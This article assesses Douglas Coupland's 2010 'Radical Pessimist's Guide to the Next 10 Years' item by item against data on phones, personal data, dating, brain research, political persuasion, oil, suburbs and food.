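# Douglas Coupland's "A Radical Pessimist's Guide to the Next 10 Years" and how its predictions turned out

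## The 2010 list and how its predictions can be tested

"A Radical Pessimist's Guide to the Next 10 Years" is a list of 45 numbered predictions and tips that Douglas Coupland wrote for *The Globe and Mail*, a Canadian national newspaper. It ran on October 8, 2010, according to the magazine profile *Douglas Coupland* (Long, 2012). Coupland, born in 1961, is a Canadian novelist, designer and visual artist who lives in Vancouver. His first novel, *Generation X* (1991), was an international bestseller, according to Penguin's *Douglas Coupland*, and popularized that name for the people born after the baby boom.

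The newspaper had a reason to run the list that week because Coupland was about to give the Massey Lectures, an annual series of five talks broadcast on Canadian public radio. A note at the foot of *A radical pessimist's guide to the next 10 years* (2010) gave the date of the first lecture as the following Tuesday, October 12. Earlier novelists in the series had given ordinary lectures, but Coupland read out a 50,000-word novel, *Player One: What Is to Become of Us*, at one chapter an hour in five cities. It opens with strangers in the bar of a Toronto airport hotel. The price of oil shoots up, explosions start outside, the power becomes unreliable and a sniper kills a man. The survivors barricade themselves in as chemical fallout lands on the airport. The list is much funnier, but its tip to "enjoy lettuce while you still can" reflects the same pessimism.

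Coupland's list reflects three worries of 2010. Boing Boing's *Douglas Coupland's depressing next ten years* (2010), posted the day after the list was published, described it as "linear predictions" from peak oil, financial malfeasance and climate change. The financial worry, about the 2008 banking crisis and the recession that followed, is clearest in item 6, on the end of the middle class. Climate change is the concern in item 4, where Coupland advised moving to one of four west-coast cities to escape the worst heat and cold.

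The phrase "peak oil" has largely dropped out of use. It refers to the view, common in 2010, that world oil output was near its maximum and would soon decline, making oil permanently expensive. Output from a single oil field rises, levels off and falls as the easy oil runs out, and proponents expected world output to do the same. That would threaten everything that depended on cheap driving, from outer suburbs to vegetables delivered by truck. Coupland mentioned oil by name only once, in item 8, but items 9 (the suburbs) and 13 (the lettuce) make little sense without the idea of peak oil. World output kept rising through most of the decade. Coupland had this fear as early as high school, and recalled in an essay on the end of the world (Coupland, 2021) making dioramas of gas stations that straddled the San Andreas fault, which combined the 1973 oil crisis with an earthquake.

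The glossary that accompanied the list is a good guide to what kind of forecasting this was. Coupland first published "A Dictionary of the Near Future" in *The New York Times* on September 13, 2010, according to W5 Insight's *How Will History View the Near Future*. The *Globe* then ran its own version, "A glossary of new terms for a messed-up future," which web readers could easily miss, according to the blog post *Wisdom from our Frozen Brethren from the North (part 2)* (2010). Although both titles refer to the future, Coupland introduced the words in *New terms for new sensations*, the reprint in Britain's *Independent*, as a way "to encapsulate our present moment."

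Several of these words for the present closely match predictions on the list. "Blank-collar workers" are formerly middle-class people who will never be middle-class again and never come to terms with it, which is nearly identical to item 6. "Denarration," the process by which a life stops feeling like a story, matches item 28. "Omniscience fatigue," the burnout of being able to look up nearly anything, matches item 38 ("Knowing everything will become dull"). Two years later, Coupland described the general habit to Long as a taste for things that are "not culturally visible yet," meaning things that already exist and that the writer's job is to notice first.

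A good part of the list consists of predictions that trends already under way in 2010 would continue. These are easier to get right than predictions that a trend will change direction.

### Sorting the 45 items

A typical item has a short heading, often a joke, followed by a few sentences that may also be a joke. Sixteen items have only a heading. Coupland gave no probabilities and almost no quantities, and the list's only future date is 2112, in the advice to sponsor a medical student from that year's graduating class. A reader who wants to score the list in 2020 therefore has to decide first which items contain a claim that could be wrong.

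| Kind of item | Item numbers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that could clearly fail | 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 13, 14, 18, 19, 20, 30, 42, 43 | 13 |
| Trends checkable against data | 5, 10, 11, 16, 24, 26, 27, 32, 33, 37, 41 | 11 |
| Pure advice | 12, 15 | 2 |
| Mood, taste or joke | 1, 2, 3, 17, 21, 22, 23, 25, 28, 29, 31, 34, 35, 36, 38, 39, 40, 44, 45 | 19 |

The 13 claims and 11 trends make up the 24 scored items, which are those that evidence could show to be right or wrong. Some of the sorting is a matter of judgment. Items 4 and 8 are phrased as advice, but the text under each heading contains a claim about the world. In item 8 ("Try to live near a subway entrance"), the claim is that property near the subway would be the only real estate to hold its value. Item 12 ("Expect less") contains no such claim. Item 21 is a medical prediction that punning will turn out to be a neurological glitch.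 It could in principle be tested, but it seems better to treat it as a joke.

The unscored items are untestable for different reasons. "Dreams will get better" (item 25) has no explanatory text, and it is unclear whether Coupland meant sleeping dreams or ambitions. No one keeps a record of how good dreams are. No sales figure or survey would settle whether "IKEA will become an ever-more-spiritual sanctuary" (item 39).

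Item 1, "It's going to get worse," is hard to test, although it reads like the thesis of the whole list. Coupland did not write what would get worse, or for whom. He adds that the elevator only goes down and will stop "at some point." Readers can cite politics or the weather as evidence that the 2010s went badly, or incomes or health as evidence that they went well.

### The test for each scored item

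Four questions go to each of the 24 scored items.

The headings in Coupland's list often differ from the text below them. In the heading of item 20, he wrote only that North America "can" fragment, which continued unity could not disprove. In the text, he wrote that Quebec "will decide" to leave Canada, a prediction that can be proved wrong. The heading of item 37 is that people will stop caring how they look to others, but the text is about the growing number of subcultures a person can join. Where the text is more definite than the heading, it is fairer to judge the text.

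Was it already happening in 2010? If so, the item is a trend continuation, and Coupland earns less for it.

Each prediction is judged at the end of 2020, when the ten years were over, and again in December 2026. At the first date, a prediction held up, partly held up or failed. Some that failed then have since come true, and these are classed as late. They don't count as successes, because Coupland's deadline was ten years, but they are kept separate from predictions that still have not come true.

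Testing a prediction includes checking whether the outcome happened for the reason Coupland gave. In item 8, he expected homes near subway stations to hold their value "in a world of crazy-expensive oil." But such homes can also gain value because people like city life or because too few of them exist. If their prices rose while oil stayed affordable, his advice would have been good even though the forecast behind it was wrong.

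Item 11, "Old people won't be quite so clueless," is a simple case to run through all four. Coupland says there will be no more "the Google," because old people "will be just that little bit younger." He meant that people who had used computers at work would keep their habits as they grew old. Surveys don't measure cluelessness, so internet use has to stand in for it, though a person can be online and still be confused by the technology.

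Surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, found that about four in ten Americans aged 65 and over used the internet in 2010. That was already far above the 2000 level, so item 11 predicted that an existing trend would continue. By 2021 about three-quarters were online, and by 2024 about nine in ten. The prediction held up, and it has become more true since the deadline.

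The reason mostly holds up as well. Around three-quarters of Americans in their late fifties and early sixties were online in 2010, and ten years later those people made up more than half of the over-65s. By a rough calculation, aging alone would have lifted the share of over-65s online to about two-thirds by 2020, even if no one had taken up the internet after 2010. That accounts for most of the rise. The rest must come from older people who learned late, perhaps because the technology got easier. In *A Radical Pessimist's Predictions After 10 Years*, a blogger's item-by-item review, Shivar credits Facebook and interface designers for item 11 and does not mention aging. Shivar's explanation is probably the better one for the years after 2021, when the share rose faster than a population can age.

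### Earlier judgments

Readers in 2010 mostly enjoyed the list but objected to its mood. In *Douglas Coupland gives counsel on the next 10 years*, Wei (2010) loved it but admitted not knowing what some items meant. The blogger at kottke.org wrote in one of the site's *posts about Douglas Coupland* that "even the stuff that seems wrong makes you think."

The more critical replies came from people who write about the future. Futurismic's *Rejoinders to Coupland's pessimism* (2010), from a blog on science fiction and futurism, quotes Jeremiah Tolbert's responses at length. Against item 28, that it would become harder to see one's life as a story, Tolbert objected that people have arranged their experience as stories since they painted on cave walls, and asked whether Coupland expected a change in brain chemistry too. Tolbert called item 45, that "we will accept the obvious truth that we brought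 this upon ourselves," the most optimistic prediction about human nature anyone had made yet. Both points are good, but they concern unscored items. Readers raised sharper objections in the comments. One called item 20 "dead wrong" because the United States has nothing like the geography or traditions of the Eastern Bloc. Another pointed out that Vancouver and San Diego, two of Coupland's refuges from the climate, would face rising seas.

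Kevin Roberts, then head of the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi, answered radical pessimism with "radical optimism." In *Choosing Optimism*, he points out that gloomy predictions were also easy to make during the Second World War, after the dot-com crash and after 9/11, and that people banded together and recovered each time. His argument is about temperament, since he calls optimism "a choice" and does not try to show that any particular prediction would fail.

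Jim Leftwich wrote a rival list as a guest on Boing Boing, and Futurismic reproduced three of its items. One predicted that memes would go mainstream and grandmothers would send them. They did, though the Futurismic blogger replied that this was already happening in the family, which makes the prediction a trend continuation. In another, Leftwich expected farmers' markets and backyard gardens to bring more people fresh local food, and in some cases to replace processed food. Fresh vegetables did not disappear, and Shivar reports that lettuce seemed fine both in the grocery store and in the garden, so Leftwich was closer on the one subject both lists cover. This doesn't show whether home-grown food displaced processed food, which is a much bigger claim. The third item, "You'll get by and make the best of it," is as hard to refute as anything Coupland wrote.

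The *Globe* reprinted the list in December 2020, when the ten years were up. The date comes from a Maclean's interview, *Douglas Coupland on his new book, 'Binge'*, which mentions a reprint "last Christmas" and refers to the television series *Squid Game* as a current craze, placing the interview in the autumn of 2021. The magazine called the predictions "not bad at all" but cited only number 41, on planting images in voters' minds. Coupland did not score the predictions in the interview, but sounded cheerful about people's unwanted online selves: "We'll stop caring about that. Things will be just fine." In an essay a few months earlier, Coupland had written of no longer believing in the end of the world, having lived to see acid rain and the ozone hole "be fixed." The essay does not mention the list, but its outlook is plainly less pessimistic than the list's image of an elevator that only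 goes down.

Shivar's review is the only one of these that goes through every item. It counts from 2012, when Shivar bookmarked the list, and mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so Coupland's predictions get about two extra years. The verdicts are quick, often funny and mostly positive, but less so for the claims that could clearly fail. Shivar accepts all 11 of the checkable trends and about 15 of the 19 items of mood, taste or joke. Of the 13 claims that could clearly fail, Shivar accepts three (19, 30 and 42), rejects six (4, 7, 9, 13, 14 and 20) and is undecided or joking about the other four.

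An overall impression that Coupland did well therefore depends heavily on statements that nothing could have contradicted. Shivar partly recognizes this, saying that item 1 has an astrologer's feel: "You hear what you want to hear." Even the three predictions Shivar accepts are weakly supported. Item 42 predicts that people will shop online from their jail cells, and Shivar responds only with a sigh and "oh how very true," giving no figures for prisoners or their shopping.

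A review of professional futurists by the programmer Dan Luu shows even more clearly how much a success rate depends on the grading. To avoid picking easy targets, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those of their predictions that were old enough to judge. All of them did badly. Patrick Dixon scored 10 percent, Ray Kurzweil 7 percent and Michio Kaku 3 percent. Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's predictions were mostly too vague to score, a problem Coupland's list shares. Luu's figure for Kurzweil comes from the same list of predictions that Kurzweil's admirers had cited for a success rate of 86 percent, which counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct or "essentially correct".

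These percentages can't be compared directly with a figure for Coupland, because he was a novelist writing for a newspaper, the futurists offered their forecasts as serious work, and another grader would score the predictions differently. Luu's account of why people failed is more useful. The poor predictors applied one or two big ideas, such as coming environmental doom or endless exponential growth, to every subject, and knew each subject only at "cocktail party" level. Coupland used peak oil this way in items 8, 9 and 13. Poor predictors also tended to advertise a few hits without seriously examining their misses, and Maclean's did roughly the same for Coupland in its verdict on his list.

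For comparison, Luu added some people with better records, but chose them from memory and admits that this could bias the selection. The software engineer Steve Yegge, who knew the industry from working at Amazon and Google, scored 50 percent. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 percent, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions and making very conservative ones himself. Someone can therefore get a perfect score by mainly predicting that nothing dramatic will happen. Coupland made riskier predictions about the suburbs and Quebec, and a simple count of correct predictions doesn't account for that risk.

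## Predictions about the internet, privacy and personal life

Eleven of the 24 scored items are about how people would live with the internet and with one another. Six of these (5, 10, 26, 27, 32 and 41) consist only of a heading, so the verdict can depend on how a reader interprets that one sentence.

### Connection

In item 5, Coupland wrote that people would often feel like "a dog leashed to a pole outside the grocery store," with separation anxiety as their permanent state. He didn't say what they would be separated from, but the natural reading, which Shivar shares, is the phone and everyone they can reach with it.

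Between 80 and 85 percent of American adults had a cellphone in 2010, according to Pew Research Center's *Mobile phone ownership*, but most of those phones were not smartphones. In May 2011, 35 percent of adults owned a smartphone, the earliest figure in Pew's *What we know about internet use, smartphone ownership and digital divides* (2026). Smartphone ownership reached 85 percent in early 2021 and 91 percent in 2025. The share of adults who said they were online "almost constantly" rose from 21 percent in 2015 to 31 percent in early 2021, according to Pew's *About three-in-ten U.S. adults say they are 'almost constantly' online* (2021). By 2025 it was 41 percent, and 63 percent among people under 30.

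Attachment to phones clearly grew, but the evidence that people are anxious without them is weaker than some prevalence figures make it appear. Researchers call this anxiety "nomophobia," from "no mobile phone phobia." The word dates from 2008, two years before Coupland's list, according to *Prevalence and Associated Factors of Nomophobia Amongst the General Population*. It is not a diagnosis in the American psychiatric manual. *Which Symptoms of Nomophobia, Social Networking Site Addiction* cites a meta-analysis of 43 studies that put its prevalence at about 94 percent. That figure is weaker support for item 5 than it seems, because the usual measure sets a low threshold. The standard questionnaire has 20 statements, each rated from 1 to 7, and anyone who scores above the minimum of 20 counts as at least mildly nomophobic. Severe cases are much rarer. In a meta-analysis of nurses in Italy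 and Turkey, *Prevalence and severity of nomophobia among nurses*, 68 percent had some degree of nomophobia but only 7 percent had it severely.

Coupland's prediction should fit teenagers best. Pew Research Center's *How Teens and Parents Approach Screen Time* reports that in a fall 2023 survey, 44 percent of American teens said being without their phone made them anxious at least sometimes, while 72 percent said it made them feel peaceful at least sometimes. Only minorities felt either emotion often. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German experiment that also counts against the prediction. It randomly assigned people to give up their smartphones for a week, use them an hour less each day, or carry on as usual. Both restricted groups ended up less anxious and more satisfied with life than the third, and the benefits lasted best among those who had only cut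 back. Item 5 was partly right, since constant connection became normal without making people permanently anxious.

Item 10 compares connectedness to computer speed and claims that nobody can go back to having less of it. The claim had clearly held up by the end of the ten years, as every measure of connectedness had risen over the decade. Governments made the serious attempts to reduce connectedness later, and aimed them at children.

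In 2018, American schools mostly left phone rules to individual teachers, but by late 2025, 35 states had laws or policies on phones in schools, 22 of them passed that year, according to Prinstein and Evans (2026), in *Cell Phone Policies in Schools*. The strictest schools make students lock their phones in a pouch. Burland, Carminucci and colleagues (2026), in *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth*, studied about 3.3 million students and found that pouches cut the number of phones in use at school by roughly 20 percent. Annual growth in math and reading scores rose by about 0.01 standard deviations, which the researchers equate to one or two weeks of extra teaching. Barshay (2026), in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*, points out that even a gain ten times larger would usually count as small, and that an earlier national study had found an effect near zero.

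Australia went further and barred under-16s from holding accounts on the major social media platforms from December 10, 2025. *Early days, early insights*, by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, compares surveys taken just before the ban and about three months after it. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, but the share using social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. eSafety mainly blames platforms for failing to check ages properly. Most children aged 10 to 15 were on social media as often as before, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). A separate study of 408 adolescents, described in Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), found that 15 to 19 percent had used a fake account and that some had borrowed an account from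 family or friends.

More than 20 countries have taken steps to restrict children's social media use, according to an AFP count reported in *Countries move to ban social media for children* (Ayobami, 2026). *The World’s Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) finds that governments generally prefer rules for safer design to full bans. California's new law, for instance, lets under-16s use social media but forbids platforms to offer them addictive features. Three months is too short to judge the Australian ban, and stricter age checks might work better. So far, though, laws have reduced children's connectedness only slightly, and item 10 still stands.

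In item 33, Coupland predicted that others would see people who refuse new technology as passive-aggressive control freaks. His example was Karen, who has no cellphone and leaves everyone guessing about the restaurant. Karen was already unusual in 2010, so this was a joke about the present. By 2025 only about one American adult in eleven had no smartphone. The prediction partly held up, since being unreachable became more of a nuisance to others, but it is not clear that people came to see it as a character flaw. No survey seems to have asked whether people resent it as manipulation, and some evidence points the other way. In the 2023 Pew survey, 39 percent of teens said they had cut back on social media, which suggests that moderate refusal is ordinary. After the Australian ban, the share of children who felt they were missing out by not having social media fell from 43.3 to 36.3 percent,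 perhaps because more of their friends were off it too.

### Personal data

In item 16, one of the more precise predictions on the list, Coupland wrote that shopping habits, blog posts and security-camera appearances would combine into "a virtual being that you may neither like nor recognize." Much of the technology for this existed in 2010. That summer a *Wall Street Journal* investigation found that the 50 most popular American websites installed an average of 64 tracking files each on a visitor's computer.

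The process starts with an identifier, such as a loyalty-card number, an email address or a phone's advertising code. Each purchase or page view creates a record with that identifier, and a company with two sets of records can join them wherever the identifiers match. The company then compares the person with others whose circumstances it already knows. If people who buy certain things in a certain order usually turn out to be pregnant or in debt, anyone else who does the same gets a high score for pregnancy or debt. The person never entered that information anywhere, so they have no entry to remember or correct.

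Charles Duhigg's *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012) describes how statisticians at the American retailer Target studied women on its baby-shower registry. They found about 25 products, including unscented lotion and mineral supplements, that together indicated a pregnancy and its approximate due date. Target then sent likely mothers coupons for baby goods. After realizing that this alarmed people, it mixed in offers for things like lawn mowers so that the selection would look random. Duhigg's well-known anecdote about a father who learned of his teenage daughter's pregnancy this way is secondhand, but his account of the method does not rely on it.

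The trade in personal data was also much bigger than one store. In a 2014 report, the US Federal Trade Commission found that one data broker, a company that collects and sells such data, had 3,000 categories of data for nearly every American consumer. Camera images later became part of the profile. Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* in January 2020 that the company Clearview AI had copied more than three billion photos from the web so that police could identify people from photographs or camera stills.

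More recently, ordinary writing has become an identifier too. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used language models, the technology behind chatbots, to match pseudonymous accounts to other profiles of the same person. In the best case, the models linked 68 percent of the accounts while keeping 90 percent of their matches correct, whereas older methods linked almost none. Someone who has posted for years under a false name may therefore have revealed enough about their jobs, homes and hobbies for a program to identify them. Item 16 held up by 2020 for the reason Coupland gave, and the profile has become harder to escape since. In the 2021 Maclean's interview, he was still talking about people's "data stain."

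### Social life and taste

"Being alone will become easier" (item 26) might mean that solitude would become more convenient, more acceptable or less painful. Americans did spend more time alone. In *US Trends in Social Isolation, Social Engagement, and Companionship*, Kannan and Veazie (2023) used a government survey in which people account for a full day. Average time alone rose from 285 minutes a day in 2003 to 309 in 2019, and then to 333 in the pandemic year of 2020. Time with friends fell from 60 minutes to 34 and then to 20. The 2025 *World Happiness Report* found that in 2023 about one in four Americans had eaten every meal alone the previous day, 53 percent more than in 2003.

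The prediction about solitude partly held up, in that streaming, delivery apps and remote work made it practical to spend a whole day without company. People may be alone more because they enjoy it or because arranging anything else has become harder, and time diaries don't show which. A meta-analysis by Buecker and colleagues (2021) found that loneliness among young adults rose gradually from 1976 to 2019, which is hard to reconcile with solitude becoming easier to bear.

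Item 27, "Hooking up will become ever more mechanical and binary," looks much more accurate. Online dating was well established in 2010, and Grindr, an app that showed gay men other users nearby, had launched the year before. Tinder arrived in 2012 and reduced the first decision about a stranger to a binary choice, a swipe right for yes or left for no. Pew found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 24 who had used a dating app rose from 5 percent in 2013 to 22 percent in 2015. By 2022 more than half of adults under 30 had tried a dating site or app.

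"Mechanical" is also accurate. *A First Look at User Activity on Tinder* (Tyson et al., 2016) used test profiles and found that the male ones matched with only 0.6 percent of the people they liked, compared with about 10 percent for the female ones. Such a low match rate gives men good reason to like nearly everyone and sort through the replies, and about a third of the men surveyed said they did. Casual sex became less common among young Americans between 2007 and 2017, but Coupland's prediction was about how people would hook up, not how often. Item 27 held up at the deadline, though Tinder's format may now be past its peak. The British regulator Ofcom reported that Tinder lost nearly 600,000 users in Britain between May 2023 and May 2024, and Tinder's parent company had fewer paying customers in 2025 than a year earlier.

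Coupland's prediction in item 32 that music would "shed all age barriers" partly held up. The musical generation gap had already narrowed a lot by the time he wrote. In a 1966 survey, 44 percent of American adults disliked rock and roll, but by 2009, Pew found that rock was the favorite genre of every age group under 65. Streaming then gave listeners of all ages access to nearly all recorded music for the same monthly fee, but their tastes still mostly differed by age. Seth Stephens-Davidowitz analyzed Spotify data in *The Songs That Bind* (2018) and found that people's favorites clustered around songs released in their early teens. Radiohead's "Creep" ranked 164th among 38-year-old men but missed the top 300 among men ten years older or younger. Research published in 2025, based on 15 years of listening by more than 40,000 users of the music site Last.fm, found that young listeners share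 much of their music with each other, while older listeners' tastes become more individual and lean toward the music of their youth.

Item 37, "People will stop caring how they appear to others," is one of the worst predictions on the list if read literally, though Shivar thought it might be the most accurate. In a 2018 Pew survey, 43 percent of American teens felt pressure to post only things that made them look good to others. Curran and Hill (2019), in *Perfectionism Is Increasing Over Time*, combined data on more than 41,000 American, Canadian and British college students from 1989 to 2016. The students' belief that other people demand perfection of them rose faster than other kinds of perfectionism. In 2017, 55 percent of American facial plastic surgeons reported patients who wanted to look better in selfies.

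Item 37 partly held up, but only in the text under its heading, which predicted ever more subcultures. Social media did produce many small styles with their own names, such as cottagecore and dark academia, and a fan-run website now catalogs hundreds of them. But people join these subcultures largely by posting pictures of themselves, which requires caring a good deal about how they look.

### Explaining minds

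In item 24, Coupland expected much of what people call personality to be "explained away as structural and chemical functions of the brain." This was reasonable in 2010. That year, DeYoung and colleagues scanned 116 adults for *Testing Predictions From Personality Neuroscience* and linked four of the five main personality traits to the size of particular brain regions. Extraverts, for example, had more volume in a region involved in processing rewards.

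Larger studies did not confirm this. Avinun and colleagues (2020) scanned 1,107 students and found little evidence of a link between the five traits and brain structure. Marek and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible Brain-Wide Association Studies Require Thousands of Individuals*, showed why the early results were unreliable. Using scans from about 50,000 people, they found that the typical correlation between a brain measure and a psychological one was only around 0.01. In a small sample, chance alone regularly produces correlations many times that size, and journals tend to publish the striking ones. Personality must still depend on the brain in some way, but nobody can determine it from a scan.

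Shivar accepts item 24 for a different reason, arguing that popular medicine and mental health awareness have made people easier to explain. This is partly right, since many more people now account for their habits by saying they have ADHD or are autistic. But item 24 failed, because doctors make those diagnoses from behavior and personal history, and Coupland described explanations based on the brain.

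Item 30 also required a more unusual scientific change. Coupland thought medicine would come to see some conditions as failures of the brain's ability to put things in order, and gave dyslexia as the commonly known example. The mainstream view in 2010 was that dyslexia came mainly from difficulty with the sounds that make up words. The American psychiatric manual of 2013 classed it under learning disorders, as a pattern of trouble with word recognition, decoding and spelling. The International Dyslexia Association's revised definition of 2025 kept reading and spelling at the center and described several contributing causes, with no mention of a general sequencing fault.

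Researchers have tested Coupland's idea, probably without having heard of it. Szmalec and colleagues (2011), in *Order or Disorder?*, found that adults with dyslexia were worse at learning repeated sequences, even nonverbal ones, and suggested that a problem with learning order might underlie dyslexia. Staels and Van den Broeck (2015) tested this hypothesis in children and adolescents and found no solid evidence for it. The prediction failed, and medicine has not come closer to adopting the idea since.

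### Politics

In item 41, Coupland writes that the future of politics is the "careful and effective" implanting of "images that can never be removed" in voters' minds. Maclean's asked who could argue with that, but quite a few political scientists could dispute it. By 2010, campaigns had been trying to implant such images for decades. Examples include the 1964 commercial that cut from a little girl with a daisy to a nuclear explosion, and the 1988 ads about the murderer Willie Horton. Campaigns also became more careful, using better data and constantly testing their messages. Experiments can measure whether any of this was effective or permanent.

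In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the average effect of ads and canvassing on votes in general elections is zero. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with about 34,000 people, mostly using video ads from the 2016 presidential race. The ads moved opinions of a candidate by about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. Effects this small can still decide a close election, but they are far from what Coupland described.

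The effects also fade. In a 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, researchers persuaded the incumbent's team to run about $2 million of television and radio ads in places and weeks chosen at random. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) found that the television ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but that the effect had mostly disappeared about a week later.

Conversation persuades people much better than advertising does. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, found that AI beat champion debaters at changing minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight Weeks of Stealth AI Persuasion Has Little Effect on Political Views*, had a chatbot quietly argue against people's views on an economic policy whenever it came up. This approach is the closest to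 Coupland's "implanting," but after eight weeks it had moved opinion among the 3,160 participants by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Neither experiment tested images, so they are only indirect evidence on item 41. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that around 40 percent of the change in opinion remained a month after a persuasive conversation with AI, which is durable by the standards of political ads but well short of permanent.

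The best support for Coupland comes from research on corrections. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies and found that false information still influences people to some extent after they learn it is false. People also remember the Horton ads decades later. But corrections do weaken the influence of false information, and people can remember an image without voting because of it. Item 41 failed because political persuasion is usually weak and temporary.

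Only three of the eleven items (10, 16 and 27) held up in full by the deadline. Items 10 and 16 continued existing trends, since phones were spreading and companies were already assembling profiles when Coupland wrote. Only item 27 deserves much credit as a forecast. Online dating was already growing, but the yes-or-no swipe that made "binary" literally true reached the public two years after the list. The five items that partly held up (5, 26, 32, 33 and 37) all extended something visible in 2010, and most went wrong by exaggerating it with words like "permanent" and "all." Items 24 and 30, which depended on new discoveries about the brain, both failed.

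## Predictions about oil, work, cities, weather and borders

### Expensive oil

Items 8, 9, 13 and 43 all follow from the premise that oil would become permanently expensive, as believers in peak oil expected. Most people could no longer afford to commute by car from a distant suburb, so buyers would leave the suburbs and compete for homes near a subway. California lettuce would stop reaching Toronto in winter because diesel for the trucks would cost too much. Roads would get worse too, because asphalt is made from crude oil, and item 43 lists "gravel roads" first among the hazards of commuting.

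Some experts held similar views. Jeff Rubin, then chief economist at the Canadian investment bank CIBC World Markets, forecast in 2008 that oil would reach $225 a barrel by 2012. In a book published the next year, he predicted that suburbs would shrink and food would become local again. In July 2010, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that counties in Michigan and the Dakotas were grinding up paved roads and going back to gravel because they couldn't afford to resurface them.

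For a few years the forecast looked good. Brent crude, the international benchmark, averaged about $80 a barrel in 2010 and more than $108 in each of the next three years, according to *Crude Oil Prices* (2026) from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service. The price then fell to $44 in 2016. It was only $64 in 2019 and dropped to $42 in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home.

High prices had made it worthwhile to extract oil that companies used to leave in the ground. Drillers turned their wells sideways through layers of dense shale, then pumped in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure to crack the rock and release the oil. This reversed a decades-long decline in American output. The United States produced about 5.5 million barrels a day in 2010 and 12.2 million in 2019, a record at the time. Output fell to 11.3 million in 2020 because low prices discouraged drilling, according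 to the US Energy Information Administration's *U.S. crude oil production fell by 8% in 2020* (2021). By 2025 it had reached 13.6 million, the most any country had produced, according to the agency's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026). The amount of recoverable oil depends heavily on price and technique, but proponents of peak oil had treated it as nearly fixed.

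Oil became expensive again in 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28. Earlier that month, EIA (2026) had expected a glut to lower Brent to an average of $58 a barrel for the year. The war largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet from the Persian Gulf, and producers who could not ship their oil had to stop pumping it. The lost production peaked in May at 10.9 million barrels a day, according to EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). American diesel averaged $6.29 a gallon in September. Brent averaged $124 a barrel in October, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *EIA, petrol fiyatı tahminlerini üst üste dördüncü ayda da yükseltti*, a Turkish news report on the agency's November forecast.

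None of this means the peak oil assumption has belatedly come true. The shortage came from mines and missiles, and the agency expects Brent to fall to $77 by the end of 2027 as Gulf production recovers. The 2012 average was roughly $160 in 2026 money, well above October's price, and by December 2 Brent was down to about $95. American companies have also responded to high prices by drilling more, and EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) credits those prices for the growth in the Permian Basin, the country's largest shale region. Pan (2026), in *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount*, reports a suggestion by a Chinese state oil company's think tank that demand in China, the world's largest importer, may already have peaked, whereas almost everyone who wrote about a peak in 2010 meant a peak in supply.

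Cheap oil only partly explains why these four predictions failed. Oil was expensive from 2011 to 2014, so those years are a fair test of whether high prices would have had the predicted effects.

Item 9 wrongly predicted that the suburbs would decay into gang hangouts and charred stubs of houses. Big American cities did grow faster than their suburbs early in the decade, for the first time since the 1920s, according to the demographer William Frey. But that owed much to the housing crash, since young adults who could not get mortgages stayed in city apartments. The suburbs were growing faster again by the middle of the decade, and the pandemic widened their lead. The Case-Shiller index, which compares repeat sales of the same houses, rose by about 60 percent nationally between late 2010 and late 2020. Many of the street scenes in *E.T.*, the film Coupland mentions in item 9, come from Porter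 Ranch in Los Angeles, where a typical house now costs more than a million dollars.

Item 8's advice to live near a subway held up better than its prediction that such homes would be "the only real estate that will hold its value." A 2019 study for two American trade groups, representing public transit and real estate agents, looked at seven metropolitan areas between 2012 and 2016. Median home prices near transit rose between 4 and 24 percentage points more than elsewhere in the same areas. The sponsors had an interest in that result, and many of the stops served buses or light rail, but someone who bought near a subway in 2010 probably did well. The prediction failed because nearly everyone else who bought a house that year did well too.

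In 2020 some of the advantage of living near a station disappeared too. Ramani and Bloom (2021), in *The Donut Effect of COVID-19 on Cities*, found that people and businesses moved from the dense centers of large American cities to the surrounding suburbs, and that rents rose in the suburbs relative to the centers. Remote work made this possible. The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimate that Americans did about 7 percent of their full paid workdays at home in 2019, more than a third in late 2020 and a little over a quarter from 2023 on. Someone who commutes three days a week instead of five can live farther out and use the same amount of gasoline. The reasoning in 2010 did not account for this because it was based on suburban commuters making five round trips a week.

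Item 43 is a mostly comic list, including organ thieves and "snaggle-toothed crazy ladies," that predicts commuting will become dangerous and primitive. The prediction failed, though the average American journey to work did lengthen from about 25 minutes in 2010 to nearly 28 in 2019, according to the Census Bureau. Some counties continued converting little-used roads to gravel, but these conversions covered hundreds of miles in a country with millions of miles of road. Shivar's response to the item complains about Zoom updates and an uncharged scooter, minor annoyances that fairly reflect how small the problem was.

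Lettuce did run short in 2022, in both California and Australia. In California's Salinas Valley, which grows much of North America's summer and autumn lettuce, tiny insects called thrips spread a virus through the fields while a soil disease killed other plants. Growers put their losses at about $150 million, and some restaurants took lettuce off the menu. In Australia, floods destroyed crops in Queensland and New South Wales, and KFC put cabbage in its burgers. Expensive diesel added to the price that year, but the shortage came from crop losses rather than a lack of trucks.

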